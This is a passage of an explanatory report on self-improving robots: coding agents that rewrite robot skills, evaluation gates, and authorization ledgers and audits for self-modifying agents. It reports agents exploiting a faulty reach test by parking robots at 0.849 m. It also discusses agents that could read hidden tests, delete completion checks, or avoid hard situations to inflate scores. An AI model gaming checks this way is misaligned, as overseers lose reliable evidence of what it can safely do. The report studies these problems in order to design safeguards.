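(chance of reaching step *j*) × Δ*p* × (chance of completing all later steps).

If one attempt in twenty reaches the grasp, and one in ten successful grasps leads to a finished task, then raising the grasp's success rate from 50% to 90% adds only 0.2 percentage points (0.05 × 0.4 × 0.1) to the success rate of the whole task. The agents would also have little to learn from, since only about three attempts in sixty would reach the grasp.

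In the second half of the run, 57% of fridge attempts failed at the first step and fewer than 1% got past the fifth. Most of the recorded failures were therefore failures to find things, and 51 of the 57 accepted changes also dealt with finding things. A better grasping skill passed its gates in round 118 and repeatedly outperformed the old one in comparisons, but none of the next 60 attempts at any task succeeded.

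### A faulty reach test and 113 repairs

For much of the run, the evaluator counted a target as reachable if it lay within 0.85 metres of the arm's base, although a real arm can't reach every point in such a sphere. The agents' approach skill learned to park the robot with the target just inside the limit. In 276 recorded successes the distance was between 0.849 and 0.850 metres, and the grasps that followed failed because the arm couldn't reach the target.

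The agents could produce this result without deceiving anyone, because they improved the score they were given and that score was wrong. They also had a poor description of the robot. It left out the torso lift, which would have made the top shelf reachable, and gave the base's speed as less than a twentieth of the measured value.

The agents' memory was unreliable too. The test system treated 88 requests for outside models as code changes and recorded them as failures because they didn't move the robot. The proposer later read this history and did not ask again. On 15 occasions it left a problem alone because it treated an earlier request as still open.

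Some approval checks let changes through on very little evidence. Between rounds 40 and 65, the system accepted 22 changes that neither won nor lost a single comparison with the old version on fresh scenes. If the old version already did well on those scenes, the new one didn't have to do better. When Wang Jiaming re-ran 36 comparisons where the two versions had given different results, 16 of the differences didn't recur.

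Even the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect. After a paragraph warned that narrow repairs would fail the gates, the proposer made no edits in eight attempts. It made 11 edits in 12 attempts after another paragraph explained that rejected work would be the starting point for the next attempt. This is a good reason to include the improving agent's prompt in the manifest, even though the robot never reads it.

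People made 113 numbered repairs to the test system, about two for every accepted skill change. This work reduces the engineering time an owner can expect a self-improving robot to save. The agents helped with some of the repairs. When the proposer refused to change a skill and explained why, it had often found a real fault in the tests.

### Three conditions for an accepted change to help

Wang Jiaming concludes that the agents' ability to write code was rarely the main obstacle, and that an accepted change makes the robot better only if three conditions hold:

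- **Representability:** the agent receives a description of the failure that gives its actual cause.
- **Expressibility:** a solution exists among the things the agent may change.
- **Resolvability:** the test can distinguish a better version from a worse one in the situations that matter.

All three conditions held for the search skill once a person had corrected the evaluator. The top-shelf case failed the second condition because the agent could write code but couldn't give the existing model a concept of "top". It also failed the third because the gate tested the new rules on too few views.

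Ordinary software usually meets these conditions easily. When a payroll program fails a test, the test shows which figure is wrong, the fault is in code the agent can edit, and the test gives the same result every time.

The conditions are a plausible interpretation of a single run, and the experiment didn't test them. It used one simulator, one kitchen layout and three tasks, with no comparison system. During the run, people repaired the tests and switched the agents from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes. Wang Jiaming accepts that a different agent or more computing time might have solved the fridge task.

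### Systems that did improve

Two papers from October 2026 report clear gains. In *EmbodiedEvo*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent practise each task in one simulated scene, which it could reset, and run up to 100 pieces of code. The agent saved useful procedures as skills and wrote down lessons about what to check and what had gone wrong. The researchers then froze these files and gave them to new agents working in scenes the first agent hadn't seen.

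Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real*, used a simulated two-armed robot. Their system, RPG, practised 22 tasks for 15 rounds and revised a library of skills that all the tasks shared.

| | Singapore experiment | EmbodiedEvo | RPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 3 simulated kitchen tasks | 42 simulated tasks | 22 simulated tasks |
| Result | No success at the fridge or cabinet, 14 in 230 at the sink | Success rose from 8.5% to 30.2% | Success rose from 28.6% to 95.0% |
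| What the agents could change | Skills, task programs, outside models | Skills and written lessons | Skills and the system prompt |
| What they couldn't change | The test system | Model weights, robot interface, success conditions | Model weights, task definitions, success checks |
| Real robot | No | No | Yes, after the changes had stopped |

The percentages come from different tasks, so they don't show that RPG is better than EmbodiedEvo.

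In one EmbodiedEvo task, the robot had to place rings on a tic-tac-toe board. Without practice, the agent kept lifting an empty gripper and did not finish the task in any of five scenes, but it finished in all five once it had a saved procedure for gripping the rim. In another task, the robot had to watch a demonstration and repeat it. A saved lesson to wait until the demonstration ended raised the success rate from zero to 80%, although the practice also changed how the robot moved. The robot still failed every time it tried to insert a key or a set of tubes. Across 50 scenes per task, with fuller written instructions, EmbodiedEvo succeeded in 37.8% of attempts.

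Practice didn't help every agent. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 3.2% of attempts without saved files and 2.5% with files from its own practice, a drop that could be chance. With files written by GPT-6 Astra, it succeeded in 12.0%. A robot can therefore benefit more from another robot's files than from its own, but an owner who copies them is installing software and should review them as they would a new skill.

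RPG had stricter checks. It ran each proposed change on all 22 tasks, five times each, and rejected it unless the average success rate rose and no task lost more than one success. It then combined the changes that passed and tested them again, which would catch at least some conflicts between them.

RPG's results improved most, from 43.2% to 73.6%, in a round that changed only the system prompt. The new prompt discouraged the agent from repeatedly looking at the scene when it already knew enough to act. In a manifest, this would have appeared as a change to one text file. RPG's agents also repaired a lifting skill that commanded the arm to rise 6 centimetres and reported that it had, when the arm had risen only about 5.

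RPG provides some support for Wang Jiaming's first condition. One of its agents received the exact state of the simulation, and another compared that agent's attempts with failed ones and with videos of similar tasks. With both sources of diagnosis, RPG succeeded in 78.2% of attempts after five rounds. When the researchers removed either source, the figure fell to about 51%.

Wang and colleagues then calibrated a real two-armed robot, froze the software and gave it three tasks: putting a ball in a drawer and closing it, folding a towel, and passing a bowl from one hand to the other. It succeeded in all 30 trials, although that result is consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%. The towel test was also easier than the simulated one, in which RPG had succeeded in only three of ten attempts. Because the robot learned nothing during these trials, they don't show whether it can safely change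 its own software while working.

ASPIRE, an earlier system, also uses coding agents to repair robot programs in simulation. According to Zhou and colleagues, it built a library of guidance from short tasks and applied it to longer ones that it hadn't practised. Wang and colleagues ran ASPIRE's published code on their own 22 tasks and measured a success rate of 75.5%, compared with 95.0% for RPG. They developed RPG, so the comparison deserves some caution, but they gave both systems the same model and the same limits on each attempt.

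ENPIRE comes closest to a robot that improves itself in the physical world. Its agents revise the code that trains a robot's control policy, test the results on several real robots in parallel, and use an automatic procedure to reset the equipment and check for success. According to Wang Jiaming's paper, ENPIRE achieved near-perfect success on tasks that need dexterity. Zhou and colleagues point out that its pin-insertion experiment used the same task for training and testing, so that result doesn't show a broader ability.

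### How far self-improvement has gone

A robot could change much faster if it improved the way it learns as well as its skills. For example, a robot that keeps dropping wet cups could learn a firmer grip. It could also learn to choose better practice attempts, then use that method for every later skill. If each new method were better than the last, the gains could build on one another. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

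Zhou and colleagues propose a scale from L0 to L5 that separates these cases:

| Level | What the system changes by itself | Where the gain appears |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing lasting, or nothing without people's help during the improvement | |
| L1 | The software that performs tasks | The same task |
| L2 | Also the procedure that produces improvements | The same task |
| L3 | The software that performs tasks | Different tasks |
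| L4 | Also the procedure that produces improvements | Different tasks |
| L5 | As L4, with each new procedure producing better robots than the one before | Different tasks, according to an independent evaluator |

Two tasks count as different if they need different skills or the same skills in a different order. Taking a cup from a table and taking one from the top of a cabinet are the same task. Taking a cup from behind a closed cabinet door is a different task because the robot also has to open the door.

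By these criteria, RPG's measured results fit L1, because it practised and was tested on the same 22 tasks. EmbodiedEvo's main results also fit L1, but its agents did better with files from other tasks than with none, which is evidence for L3. The Singapore system doesn't reach L1 on the fridge task, because its success rate never rose above zero. ENPIRE is a candidate for L2 because it can change its training code.

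Showing that a robot has reached L5 requires a controlled comparison. Researchers would give the old and new improvement procedures identical robots, experience and budgets, then have an independent evaluator score the robots each procedure produced. Few researchers have run this comparison, and Zhou and colleagues find that the work they surveyed doesn't yet demonstrate L5 in physical robots. Their finding covers published evidence under a demanding definition, so it doesn't prove that such a robot is impossible or decades away.

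*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a different scale, from L0 to L3. Its L1 is a lasting gain in ability, its L2 is a lasting change to the improvement process, and its L3 requires evidence that the changed process works better. A supplier's "L3 robot" could therefore have a skill that carries over to other tasks, as on Zhou and colleagues' scale, or meet Han and colleagues' L3, which is close to Zhou and colleagues' L5. Zhou and colleagues also put a system that depends on human help at L0, while Han and colleagues record that help separately.

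Neither scale measures danger. An L1 robot that changes how it brakes near people could be much more dangerous than an L4 robot that learns to fold laundry.

### Three different dangers

**A software change can make a robot worse and still pass its tests.** In the Singapore experiment, the approach skill passed the reach test but left the arm unable to grasp, and the top-shelf fix passed every gate but later stopped working. These were more failures to improve than clear cases of a robot getting worse, but the same gates could let a harmful change through.

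RPG's final results were good, but its gate also has a weakness. It compares each version only with the previous one, so a task could lose one success per round and fall from five out of five to none in five rounds, as long as the average kept rising. Tasks that affect safety would need a stricter rule that a new version must pass every test the old one passed. The published results of all these systems mainly measure task success, so they provide little evidence about whether the robots also became more likely to hit someone.

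A robot can gain an ability that nobody approved, and the search skill is the clearest example. Wang Jiaming had authorised the agents in advance to use any skill that passed the gates, so they broke no rule, but nobody decided that this robot should look around for things it couldn't see. This was harmless and useful in a simulated kitchen, but a hospital robot with the same skill might drive into a patient's room and point its camera around to find a missing tray. Tests of whether the robot found the tray wouldn't check whether it should have entered the room.

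Freezing a robot's software doesn't fully prevent new behaviour. After its software had stopped changing, RPG's physical robot opened scissors, uncapped a marker and unscrewed a bottle by combining skills it already had. People had asked for each of these tasks, and the researchers present them only as demonstrations. Still, they show that approving a list of skills isn't the same as approving everything a planner can do with them.

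**The system can change the tests.** None of these experiments shows an agent doing this. The rules of the three main ones forbade it, so they can't show what an agent would do if it had the chance. The Singapore experiment did not hide its files and the fourth task from the agents until round 74. No agent is reported to have looked at them before then, but an agent that can read a hidden test can write code to pass it without changing the test.

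In one case, RPG, an agent built the practice tasks and wrote the code that checks for success. People reviewed that code, and the researchers fixed it before practice began.

There are good reasons to let agents do more of this work. The 113 repairs took people's time, the agents had correctly diagnosed several of the faults, and the faulty reach test contributed to the robot's failures. Wang Jiaming suggests letting agents propose changes to the tests, then rerunning old decisions under the new version to see which would change. A reviewer could then ask why a change rejected in round 50 would now pass.

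The replay can't show whether the new answer is right. Zhou and colleagues argue that a checking procedure that judged its own changes could learn to meet its own standard without improving the robot. They therefore require an outside evaluator whose tasks and scoring the robot's improvement procedure can't read, train on or change.

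## Limiting the authority of an agent that changes itself

An outside evaluator can judge whether a changed robot works better. Somebody must also decide whether it may keep the permissions its owner gave to the earlier version.

Suppose a hospital's patient-safety officer tests a delivery robot's software agent and, on Monday, approves it to open the pharmacy door. On Thursday the agent rewrites the program that chooses which doors to open. The robot still has the same name, login and door code, so it can still open the pharmacy door, although nobody has approved the new version. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) concludes that an agent shouldn't inherit a permission merely because its session continues.

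An agent that changes itself needs permission to alter its software, and the altered software needs permission to act, for example to open doors, spend money or drive at a certain speed. An owner can be generous with one permission and strict with the other. Letting an agent rewrite its route planner every night may be safe if the agent cannot enter the pharmacy, whichever version it runs.

### How much freedom to allow

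The strictest choice is to forbid self-modification. The robot then runs exactly the software its approvers tested, and its version manifest stays accurate until somebody updates the software. The agent can still report failures for the maker's engineers to fix in the next release. For a surgical robot, the improvements from self-modification are probably not worth the risk.

But a robot's body and surroundings change even if its software doesn't. Nguyen and colleagues list worn parts, drifting sensors, new objects and users' changing needs among the reasons a humanoid with frozen software gets worse over the years. Without calibration, the robot's measurements of its own arms would become increasingly wrong, so most bans need an exception for it.

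Alternatively, the agent may propose changes, but only people can put them into effect. People can recognise harms that no test covers, such as the loss of privacy when a robot learns to search patients' rooms. Approval also makes a named person responsible for each change.

The drawback is the staff time required. If a company has 1,000 robots that each propose one change a day, and a person needs 15 minutes to review each proposal, the reviews take 250 hours a day. A reviewer who can concentrate for six hours a day gets through 24 proposals, so the company needs 42 reviewers on duty, or about 59 on the payroll if the robots work seven days a week and the reviewers work five. One person reviewing all 1,000 proposals in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each.

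Automatic tests can remove most of this work. In the Singapore experiment, about 7% of the proposals became accepted skill changes. If the same share of the 1,000 daily proposals passed, people would have 67 to review, which would take about 17 hours. But the reviewers would also have to check the tests, which were sometimes too lenient in that experiment.

With fixed bounds, people approve a range instead of each change, as the FDA does with a predetermined change control plan. A hospital might let its robots adjust their grip between 5 and 20 newtons. A robot that starts dropping wet cups overnight can then correct itself within minutes, and reviewers can spend their time choosing the range. The bounds must limit the total change as well as each step. If each update may raise the top speed by 2%, 35 permitted updates can double it.

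The most permissive option lets authority grow as evidence accumulates, up to a ceiling that no evidence can raise. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* describes two separate rules for doing this. The first is a "transition envelope", which the owner fixes when granting a permission and which defines the changes to the agent that leave the permission valid. The second is the ceiling, which limits everything the agent may do, however good its record. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a similar scheme and stresses that authority should also shrink when the evidence for it no longer applies.

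A hospital could limit a robot to 0.5 metres per second each time it receives a new motion model, raise the limit to 0.8 after 500 hours without a collision, and never allow more than 1.0. This suits a fleet whose software changes too often for people to review every version, because a bad version's faults are likely to appear while its authority is still small.

The evidence is the weak point, because the agent may influence it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a robot can get a misleadingly high score if it avoids situations where it is likely to fail. The hospital should therefore judge the robot on every delivery it was supposed to make, including those it declined. The hospital should also choose a ceiling it could accept even if all the evidence were wrong.

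One robot can combine all four options. Its agent might have no authority over the safety controller, need a person's approval for new skills, adjust its grip within fixed limits, and earn permission to move faster.

### When one agent becomes two

An agent that changes itself can produce several successors, and its owner may keep more than one running, so a new version doesn't always replace the old one. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that checking each successor separately isn't enough.

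In one example, an agent may spend up to 100 units of money and run one copy of itself at a time. It produces two successors, both with harmless changes. Under a rule that checks each successor separately, both receive the original permissions, so together they can spend 200 units and run two copies. Permissions can also combine. If one successor is allowed to read sensitive data and the other to send messages outside the company, the pair may be able to send out data that no single agent had permission to send.

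Limiting the authority of an agent that changes itself is a known gap in the field. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and named two main unsolved problems: limiting the combined effect of many separately permitted actions, and enforcing permissions while an agent is running.

Zhu and Wang keep the permissions outside the agents, in a ledger that the agents can't edit. Whenever an agent tries to do something that needs permission, a program called a broker checks the ledger first.

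Each version that runs is a separate generation. Its identity combines a hash of its manifest, its one parent, all earlier ancestors, and a number the ledger issues only once. Two copies of identical software are therefore two generations, with separate permissions. The manifest in the researchers' prototype has eight entries, including the code, the choice of AI model, the skills, the memory rules and the settings that enforce permissions.

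All the generations descended from one grant share one budget. The ledger adds what all of them have spent, including those that have stopped, to what the active ones may still spend, and the total can never exceed the grant.

Replacement is atomic, meaning it happens completely or not at all. While a successor waits, the ledger reserves the remaining budget so that the old version can't spend it. A single transaction then ends the old version's authority and starts the new one's. If these were two separate steps, a crash between them could leave both versions active. The successor also needs approval from a source outside the proposer's control.

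When the owner revokes a generation, all its descendants lose their authority too. Nobody has to track them down, because each descendant's identity includes all its ancestors. A robot that was offline during the revocation will no longer have permission the next time it contacts the broker.

Rolling back to an old program does not restore the authority that program once had. The restored program counts as a new generation, with a new number, new evidence and a new approval. It can receive no more authority than the generation it replaces still had.

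### Dividing a budget of 100 units

Suppose an agent, G, has spent 30 of its 100 units when it splits into A and B. If A and B each received the full 100-unit permission, total spending could reach 230 units. If each received a copy of the remaining 70, it could reach 170. To keep the total within 100, the ledger has to divide the 70 units between them, for example 40 for A and 30 for B.

| Event | Spent so far | G may spend | A may spend | B may spend | C may spend | Total |
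|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner grants 100 units | 0 | 100 | | | | 100 |
| G spends 30 | 30 | 70 | | | | 100 |
| A and B replace G | 30 | 0 | 40 | 30 | | 100 |
| A spends 15 | 45 | 0 | 25 | 30 | | 100 |
| C, a rollback to G's software, replaces A | 45 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 25 | 100 |
| The owner revokes B | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 70 |

C runs the same program that once had 100 units to spend, but it gets only the 25 that A had left. After the owner revokes B, nobody can spend B's 30 units. Only an authority outside the agents can issue a new grant, and in this design that authority must wait until no generation in that population is active. For a hospital, this could mean stopping every agent that shares the budget before a new grant can be issued.

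Some permissions are harder to divide than money. In the prototype, two active generations can't hold the same permission, so if G could open the pharmacy door, only one of A and B may open it. This rule would be too strict for 24 robots that share doors. The researchers' general model can count how many generations hold a permission, but the prototype doesn't include this.

Speed doesn't add up in the same way. Splitting a limit of 1 metre per second between two robots would only make both slow. Each robot needs its own speed limit, perhaps with a cap on how many robots may use one corridor at a time.

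### What the tests and proofs establish

Zhu and Wang wrote 32 test cases and decided in advance which 14 the ledger should allow and which 18 it should refuse. They submitted each case both as a direct call and as a message, and all 64 replays produced the expected answer. Because both routes lead to the same ledger, this is closer to 32 tests of the rules than to 64.

The researchers also interrupted a replacement at 16 different points, and exactly one version was active after each restart. A separately written checking program accepted the records of all 64 replays and rejected 28 records that they had falsified.

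Simpler rules did worse on the same 32 cases:

| Rule | Correct answers | Main mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| A permission lasts as long as the agent's session | 14 | Allows all 18 violations |
| Any change to the software requires a new permission | 18 | Refuses all 14 legitimate changes |
| Each successor must stay within a fixed limit | 29 | Misses the copied budget and two violations that involve ancestors |
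| Revoking a permission also revokes everything delegated from it | 23 | Misses nine cases, including some with weakened controls or rollbacks |
| Zhu and Wang's full design | 32 | None |

The fixed limit did well partly because 24 of the cases concern changes to a single agent's software, and it would probably score lower on a test with more copying. The researchers wrote both the cases and the simplified versions of the rival rules, so their results show that the prototype follows its design, but not that it would outperform other companies' products.

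The researchers then connected the ledger to two public systems in which software agents produce changed copies of themselves, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In each, a changed copy took over and the broker refused further requests from the old version. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wrote the change themselves and did not run the system's full self-improvement process.

The design's mathematical proofs rest on ten assumptions. The most demanding for a robot is that every action needing permission goes through the broker. If a program can reach the motors or the door lock by another route, the ledger can't limit it. The records must also be impossible to rewrite, the family tree must be complete, and the description of each action must include every detail that matters. The prototype doesn't verify digital signatures or check who is sending a command, so a real system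 would have to add both.

Even if all ten assumptions hold, the proofs don't show that a generation's software is safe or that its approvers judged it well, and an agent with 40 units can still waste them all.

A robot would create further difficulties that Zhu and Wang did not test. Its motors may receive hundreds of commands a second, which is probably too many to check against a ledger, so the broker would have to approve larger actions such as "enter ward 6". If the owner revokes permission when the robot is halfway through the door, the broker will already have approved the action. The broker also refuses new requests when it can't get current information. Refusal is safe for a payment but not always for a robot holding a heavy load, so the safety controller must still be able to stop the robot safely without the broker's permission.

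### A gate that the agent can't weaken

Limiting what a changed agent may do works best when the agent is also limited in what it may change. *RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a four-legged robot that inspects a warehouse. Between missions, the system can propose changes to its task templates, its choice of skills, the information it gives each model, and how it recovers from failures.

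The agent can't use this process to change the models' weights. It also can't weaken the safety interlocks, the test that accepts or rejects its proposals, or the "commit gate", which records a step of a task as finished only if valid evidence from that attempt supports it.

One of the robot's recorded walks illustrates why an agent shouldn't control such checks. The robot had to walk an 18.83-metre circuit back to its starting point. The navigation software counted it as having arrived when it was within 0.40 metres of the goal. Because the robot started about 0.23 metres from the goal, the software also required it to leave before it could return. If an agent could delete that requirement to improve its completion rate, the software would count every circuit as finished before the robot moved.

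Each proposal has to identify the part it changes, the failures that prompted it, the intended effect, and the version to restore if it goes wrong. The system then runs a fixed set of regression tests, which include outdated evidence, repeated requests, interrupted runs and two skills competing for the same equipment. It accepts the change only if all of these conditions hold:

- The safety and evidence rules remain intact.
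- The robot does no worse on the designated tests.
- The robot improves on a measure chosen beforehand.
- The change has authorisation for release.

A mission already under way keeps its old version. If a release fails, the system returns to the last accepted one.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the robot on a real inspection that took just over four minutes. They describe how they would evaluate the self-improvement process but report no results from it, and they don't specify whether a person or a program gives the final authorisation. RegenHarness is a useful design, but there is no evidence yet that its gate stops bad changes or accepts enough good ones.

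A gate that the agent can't change may also be wrong, as the test system in the Singapore experiment often was. An owner therefore needs a separate way for people to correct the gate, with approvals as strict as those for the safety controller.

### Five layers of protection for humanoids

RegenHarness does not change the models' weights, but many humanoids learn by changing theirs. Nguyen and colleagues organise the protections for such robots into five layers. The quickest test comes first, so that the robot can reject an extreme update before spending time on a simulation.

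| Layer | What it does | A change it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Trust region | Limits how far one update can depart from the current version | A walking policy that suddenly doubles the robot's stride |
| Verification gate | Tries the update in a simulator or a learned model of the world | A faster turn that makes the robot fall |
| Monotonicity | Rejects any loss of performance on a protected set of safety measures | Better carrying combined with slower stopping |
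| Alignment | Compares the robot's goals with what its operators and users intend | A reward for speed, written by the robot, that ignores sleeping patients |
| Human envelope | Lets people pause learning, restore an earlier version and lock chosen components | Any update to a locked walking controller |

The trust region should shrink when the robot is uncertain. If a technician fits a new gripper, for example, the robot has little evidence about how the gripper behaves, so it should make only small corrections to its grasp at first, then larger ones as successful attempts accumulate.

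Research on humanoids supports parts of this scheme. In one study that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a Unitree G1 crossed a beam 20 centimetres wide twenty times without failing. The robot combined learned control with a simpler foothold planner that engineers can inspect. But twenty successful crossings are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 14%. The study also doesn't show that the robot would stay safe after repeatedly changing itself.

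Three protections are largely missing. Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that explicitly enforces monotonicity. Enforcing it is difficult because a robot has to forget some things, such as how strong a motor was before it wore out, without forgetting how to stop for a child.

Existing safeguards also mostly don't cover changes to the robot's model of its own body. Research on software agents has identified four places where self-improvement can go wrong: the model, memory, tools and workflow. Software agents have no body, so that research didn't cover errors in a body model.

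Such an error can undermine the other protections. Suppose a replacement hand is 3 centimetres longer than the old one, but nobody has updated the body model. In simulation, a new reaching movement stops 2 centimetres short of a patient's face. The verification gate passes the movement, but the real hand would hit the face.

Existing safety standards assume that a machine's certified behaviour stays fixed. Nguyen and colleagues suggest turning robot safety standards into rules that a computer can check against each proposed update. They cite ShieldAgent, which checks the actions of software agents in a similar way. Its recall was 90.1%, so it missed about one in ten of the cases it should have caught. A check with that recall would be useful on a humanoid as an extra safeguard, but not good enough as the only one.

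If all five layers fail, the robot may fall. SafeFall, which its developers tested on a full-size humanoid, predicts unavoidable falls and moves the robot into a protective posture. This reduces damage to the robot but may not protect a person standing beneath it.

### When a change should require new authorisation

Requiring new permission for every change would mean 250 hours of review a day again for the company with 1,000 robots, but never requiring it would let the hospital robot run Thursday's software under the permission given on Monday.

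Shajari proposes asking whether a change could affect the evidence or conditions that justified a permission. If it could, the system checks whether the agent's authority should change. The change might be to the agent's model, prompt, tools, settings, memory, skills or harness, or to something outside the agent. For example, if a robot moves to a ward with a ramp, the results of its stopping test on a flat floor are still accurate, but they no longer show that it can stop in the place where it works.

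Zhu and Wang sort software changes by their effect on what the agent can do. A new version can take over existing authority if it can do the same things as before, or fewer. It can't take over if it would exceed the old limits or weaken the controls. For a hospital robot, these ideas lead to rules like the following:

| What happened | What to do about the permission |
|---|---|
| The agent tidied its code, and an outside check found no change in what it can do | Transfer the permission to the new version |
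| The agent gave up an ability | Transfer only the permissions it still needs |
| The robot learned a firmer grip within an approved range | Keep the permission and record the change |
| The agent changed its model, prompt or skills in a way that nobody approved in advance | Suspend permissions that relied on tests of the old version until somebody repeats the tests |
| The agent requested a new ability or a higher limit | Ask the people who gave the original permission |
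| The agent proposed removing a check, a log or a limit | Refuse |
| The agent made a second copy of itself | Divide the permission between the copies |
| The robot returned to an older version | Approve it again, with no more authority than its predecessor had left |
| The robot moved to a ward with a ramp | Find out which tests still apply |

A permission can also become outdated between approval and action. In Shajari's example, market conditions worsen and a trading agent's spending limit falls while its order waits in a queue. Each order carries the version number of the authority the system approved it under. An order approved under version 41 can't go ahead under version 42 without a new approval. A hospital could apply the same rule to a medicine delivery that was waiting when the robot's permissions changed. Shajari tested the scheme only with a simulated broker for financial trades,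 so its performance on robots is unknown.

The hardest part is deciding which row of the table applies to a change. In the 32 test cases, Zhu and Wang specified in advance how each change affected the agent's abilities. Real changes don't come with that information, and an edit that looks like tidying may alter which doors a robot opens. As with other upgrades, whoever wrote the change shouldn't have the final say, so the row should be chosen by a person or a program that the agent can't change.

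Suppose 95% of the 1,000 daily changes are sorted as needing no new permission. Reviewers then have 50 changes to examine, which takes 12.5 hours instead of 250. But if the sorting is wrong about 1% of the other 950, nine or ten changes a day will take effect without the review they needed. Examining 20 of the 950 at random each day takes another five hours and gives reviewers about an 18% chance of coming across at least one of these mistakes on a given day, and about 75% over a week.

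## Auditing what was installed and who approved it

To find changes that nobody recorded, an auditor has to compare the software the robots run with the software the approvers signed, then trace every difference to a person, a software agent or a fault. Checking a random sample of recorded changes can't reveal unrecorded ones.

1. Collect the signed version manifests and change records from the approvers. Check each signature against the keys that were valid on that date.
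2. List every robot, using purchase invoices and network records as well as the owner's inventory. A robot missing from the inventory would otherwise escape the audit.
3. Find out what each robot runs, or each robot in a random sample.
4. Compare it, hash by hash, with the manifest approved for that robot on that date.
5. Trace every difference to its cause.
6. Keep the robot parked until somebody restores the approved version or approves the new one, and record the decision.

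The fourth step needs the date because software can be genuine and still lack approval. A hospital robot that missed an update and still runs the software in manifest 41 has validly signed software, but approval for that software ended when manifest 42 replaced manifest 41.

In the fifth step, the auditor usually finds the first clue in the altered file. If it matches an older approved version, an installation probably failed or somebody rolled the robot back. If it matches a draft in a software agent's working files, the agent probably installed it, and the auditor has to find out who gave the agent the means to do so. A few random wrong bytes suggest failing storage. If the file matches nothing, the auditor checks the login records, the USB connections and the staff rota. Until somebody explains the file, the owner should treat the change as a break-in.

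### Two change records

A useful change record lets a stranger reconstruct the decision years later. It should cover every layer of the robot's software, since the log that EU law will require covers only safety software. These are two records from the imaginary hospital, with shortened hashes:

| Field | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Old manifest, as read from the robots | 41 (b2d7) on all 24 | 42 (3c90) on 23 robots, unknown (e17b) on robot 9 |
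| New manifest | 42 (3c90) | 43 (58fa) |
| What changes | Stopping zone from 1.2 to 0.8 m, top speed from 1.0 to 0.9 m/s | Closes a security hole in the wireless software |
| Proposer | Logistics manager | Maker's security team |
| Tests | 30 stops with a full load, the longest 0.74 m | Emergency stop, obstacles, docking and a full load, on a spare robot |
| Approvers | Two from the maker, two from the hospital, all named | The same four people |
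| Time of installation | 9 March, 21:00 to 23:40 | 6 April, 01:10 to 02:30 |
| Robots affected | 1 to 24 | 1 to 24 |
| Conditions of use | Dry indoor floors, loads up to 40 kg | The same |
| Rollback | To 41, restoring both settings together | To 42 until 13 April, after that only to a newer release |

Both records have every field filled in, but the top row of the second shows that robot 9 wasn't running manifest 42 when the technician arrived. Somebody had changed the robot's software since 9 March without recording it.

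The installation program had saved the hashes it found on robot 9, and only the speed setting differed. The robot had been driving at 1.0 metre per second again, so it needed 0.825 metres to stop but had only 0.8. According to the login records, somebody used the safety password on robot 9 at 06:12 on 18 March. The technician on duty that morning said that the porters had complained about slow deliveries. The robot's start-up check would have caught the change, but robot 9 hadn't restarted in those 19 days.

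Installing manifest 43 overwrote the altered setting, so the record may be the only remaining evidence of the alteration. If the program had copied the old hash from the March record instead of reading it from each robot, the auditor would have seen no discrepancy between the two records.

Four names in the approvers' row may not represent four independent decisions. Zhu and Wang judge independence by who ultimately controls the approvers, regardless of account names. If one administrator can sign in as both of the hospital's approvers, the auditor should count them as one approver.

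When an agent changes a robot's software, the record should also show who gave the agent authority and where the information it acted on came from. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action by an agent to be traceable to a person, within the limits of what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably meet all three requirements. They also separate the history of who passed on authority from the history of where information came from. If an agent installs a grasping model because a web page recommended it, the record should name both the person who allowed the agent to install models and the web page.

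### Measured boot and remote attestation

A robot's own report of its software version is weak evidence, because an intruder can alter the software so that it reports the expected version. Measured boot provides more trustworthy evidence by storing a hash of each program before it starts, so that someone can check the list of hashes later. It differs from secure boot, which stops unapproved programs from starting. In remote attestation, the robot sends a signed copy of the list to another computer.

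Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, give the parts of this process common names. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued the document for information and not as a standard. On robot 17, the process would work like this:

1. The robot starts through the same chain of programs as in secure boot, up to the operating system's kernel, but each program stores the hash of the next one in protected hardware before starting it.
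2. The kernel hashes the robot's programs, weights, skills, prompts and settings, if the maker has extended the chain that far.
3. The auditor's computer, called the verifier, sends the robot a random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. The protected hardware signs the stored hashes together with the random number. This signed report is the "evidence".
5. The verifier checks the signature and the number, then compares the hashes with the "reference values", which are the hashes it expects.
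6. The verifier signs its result and passes it to whoever relies on it. The hospital's fleet system might keep robot 17 in its dock until it passes.

A malicious kernel can't erase the measurements taken before it started. A Trusted Platform Module, a common security chip, hashes each new measurement together with the previous stored value and stores the result. The kernel can add measurements but has no practical way to get back to the value a clean start would have produced.

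The verifier also needs a reason to trust the signing key. The manufacturer usually supplies an "endorsement", a signed statement that the key belongs to genuine protected hardware. Manufacturers typically supply the reference values too, which weakens an audit because a version the maker had signed secretly would pass if the maker had also added it to those values. The hospital should instead take its reference values from the manifest that both organisations signed.

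A robot's smaller computers can each sign their own report and send it through the main computer, as in Uptane. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues call a machine arranged this way a composite device. If a joint controller can't produce a signed report, a technician has to read its software directly.

Researchers have also designed ways to check a whole group of devices together. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes several, including one suited to drone swarms whose connections keep changing. *ESAU* (2026) defines security against an attacker who can alter the software on any device and the messages it sends. In this definition, the verifier gives one yes-or-no answer for the whole swarm, so an auditor who got a "no" would still have to find which robot caused it.

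### What attestation can't detect

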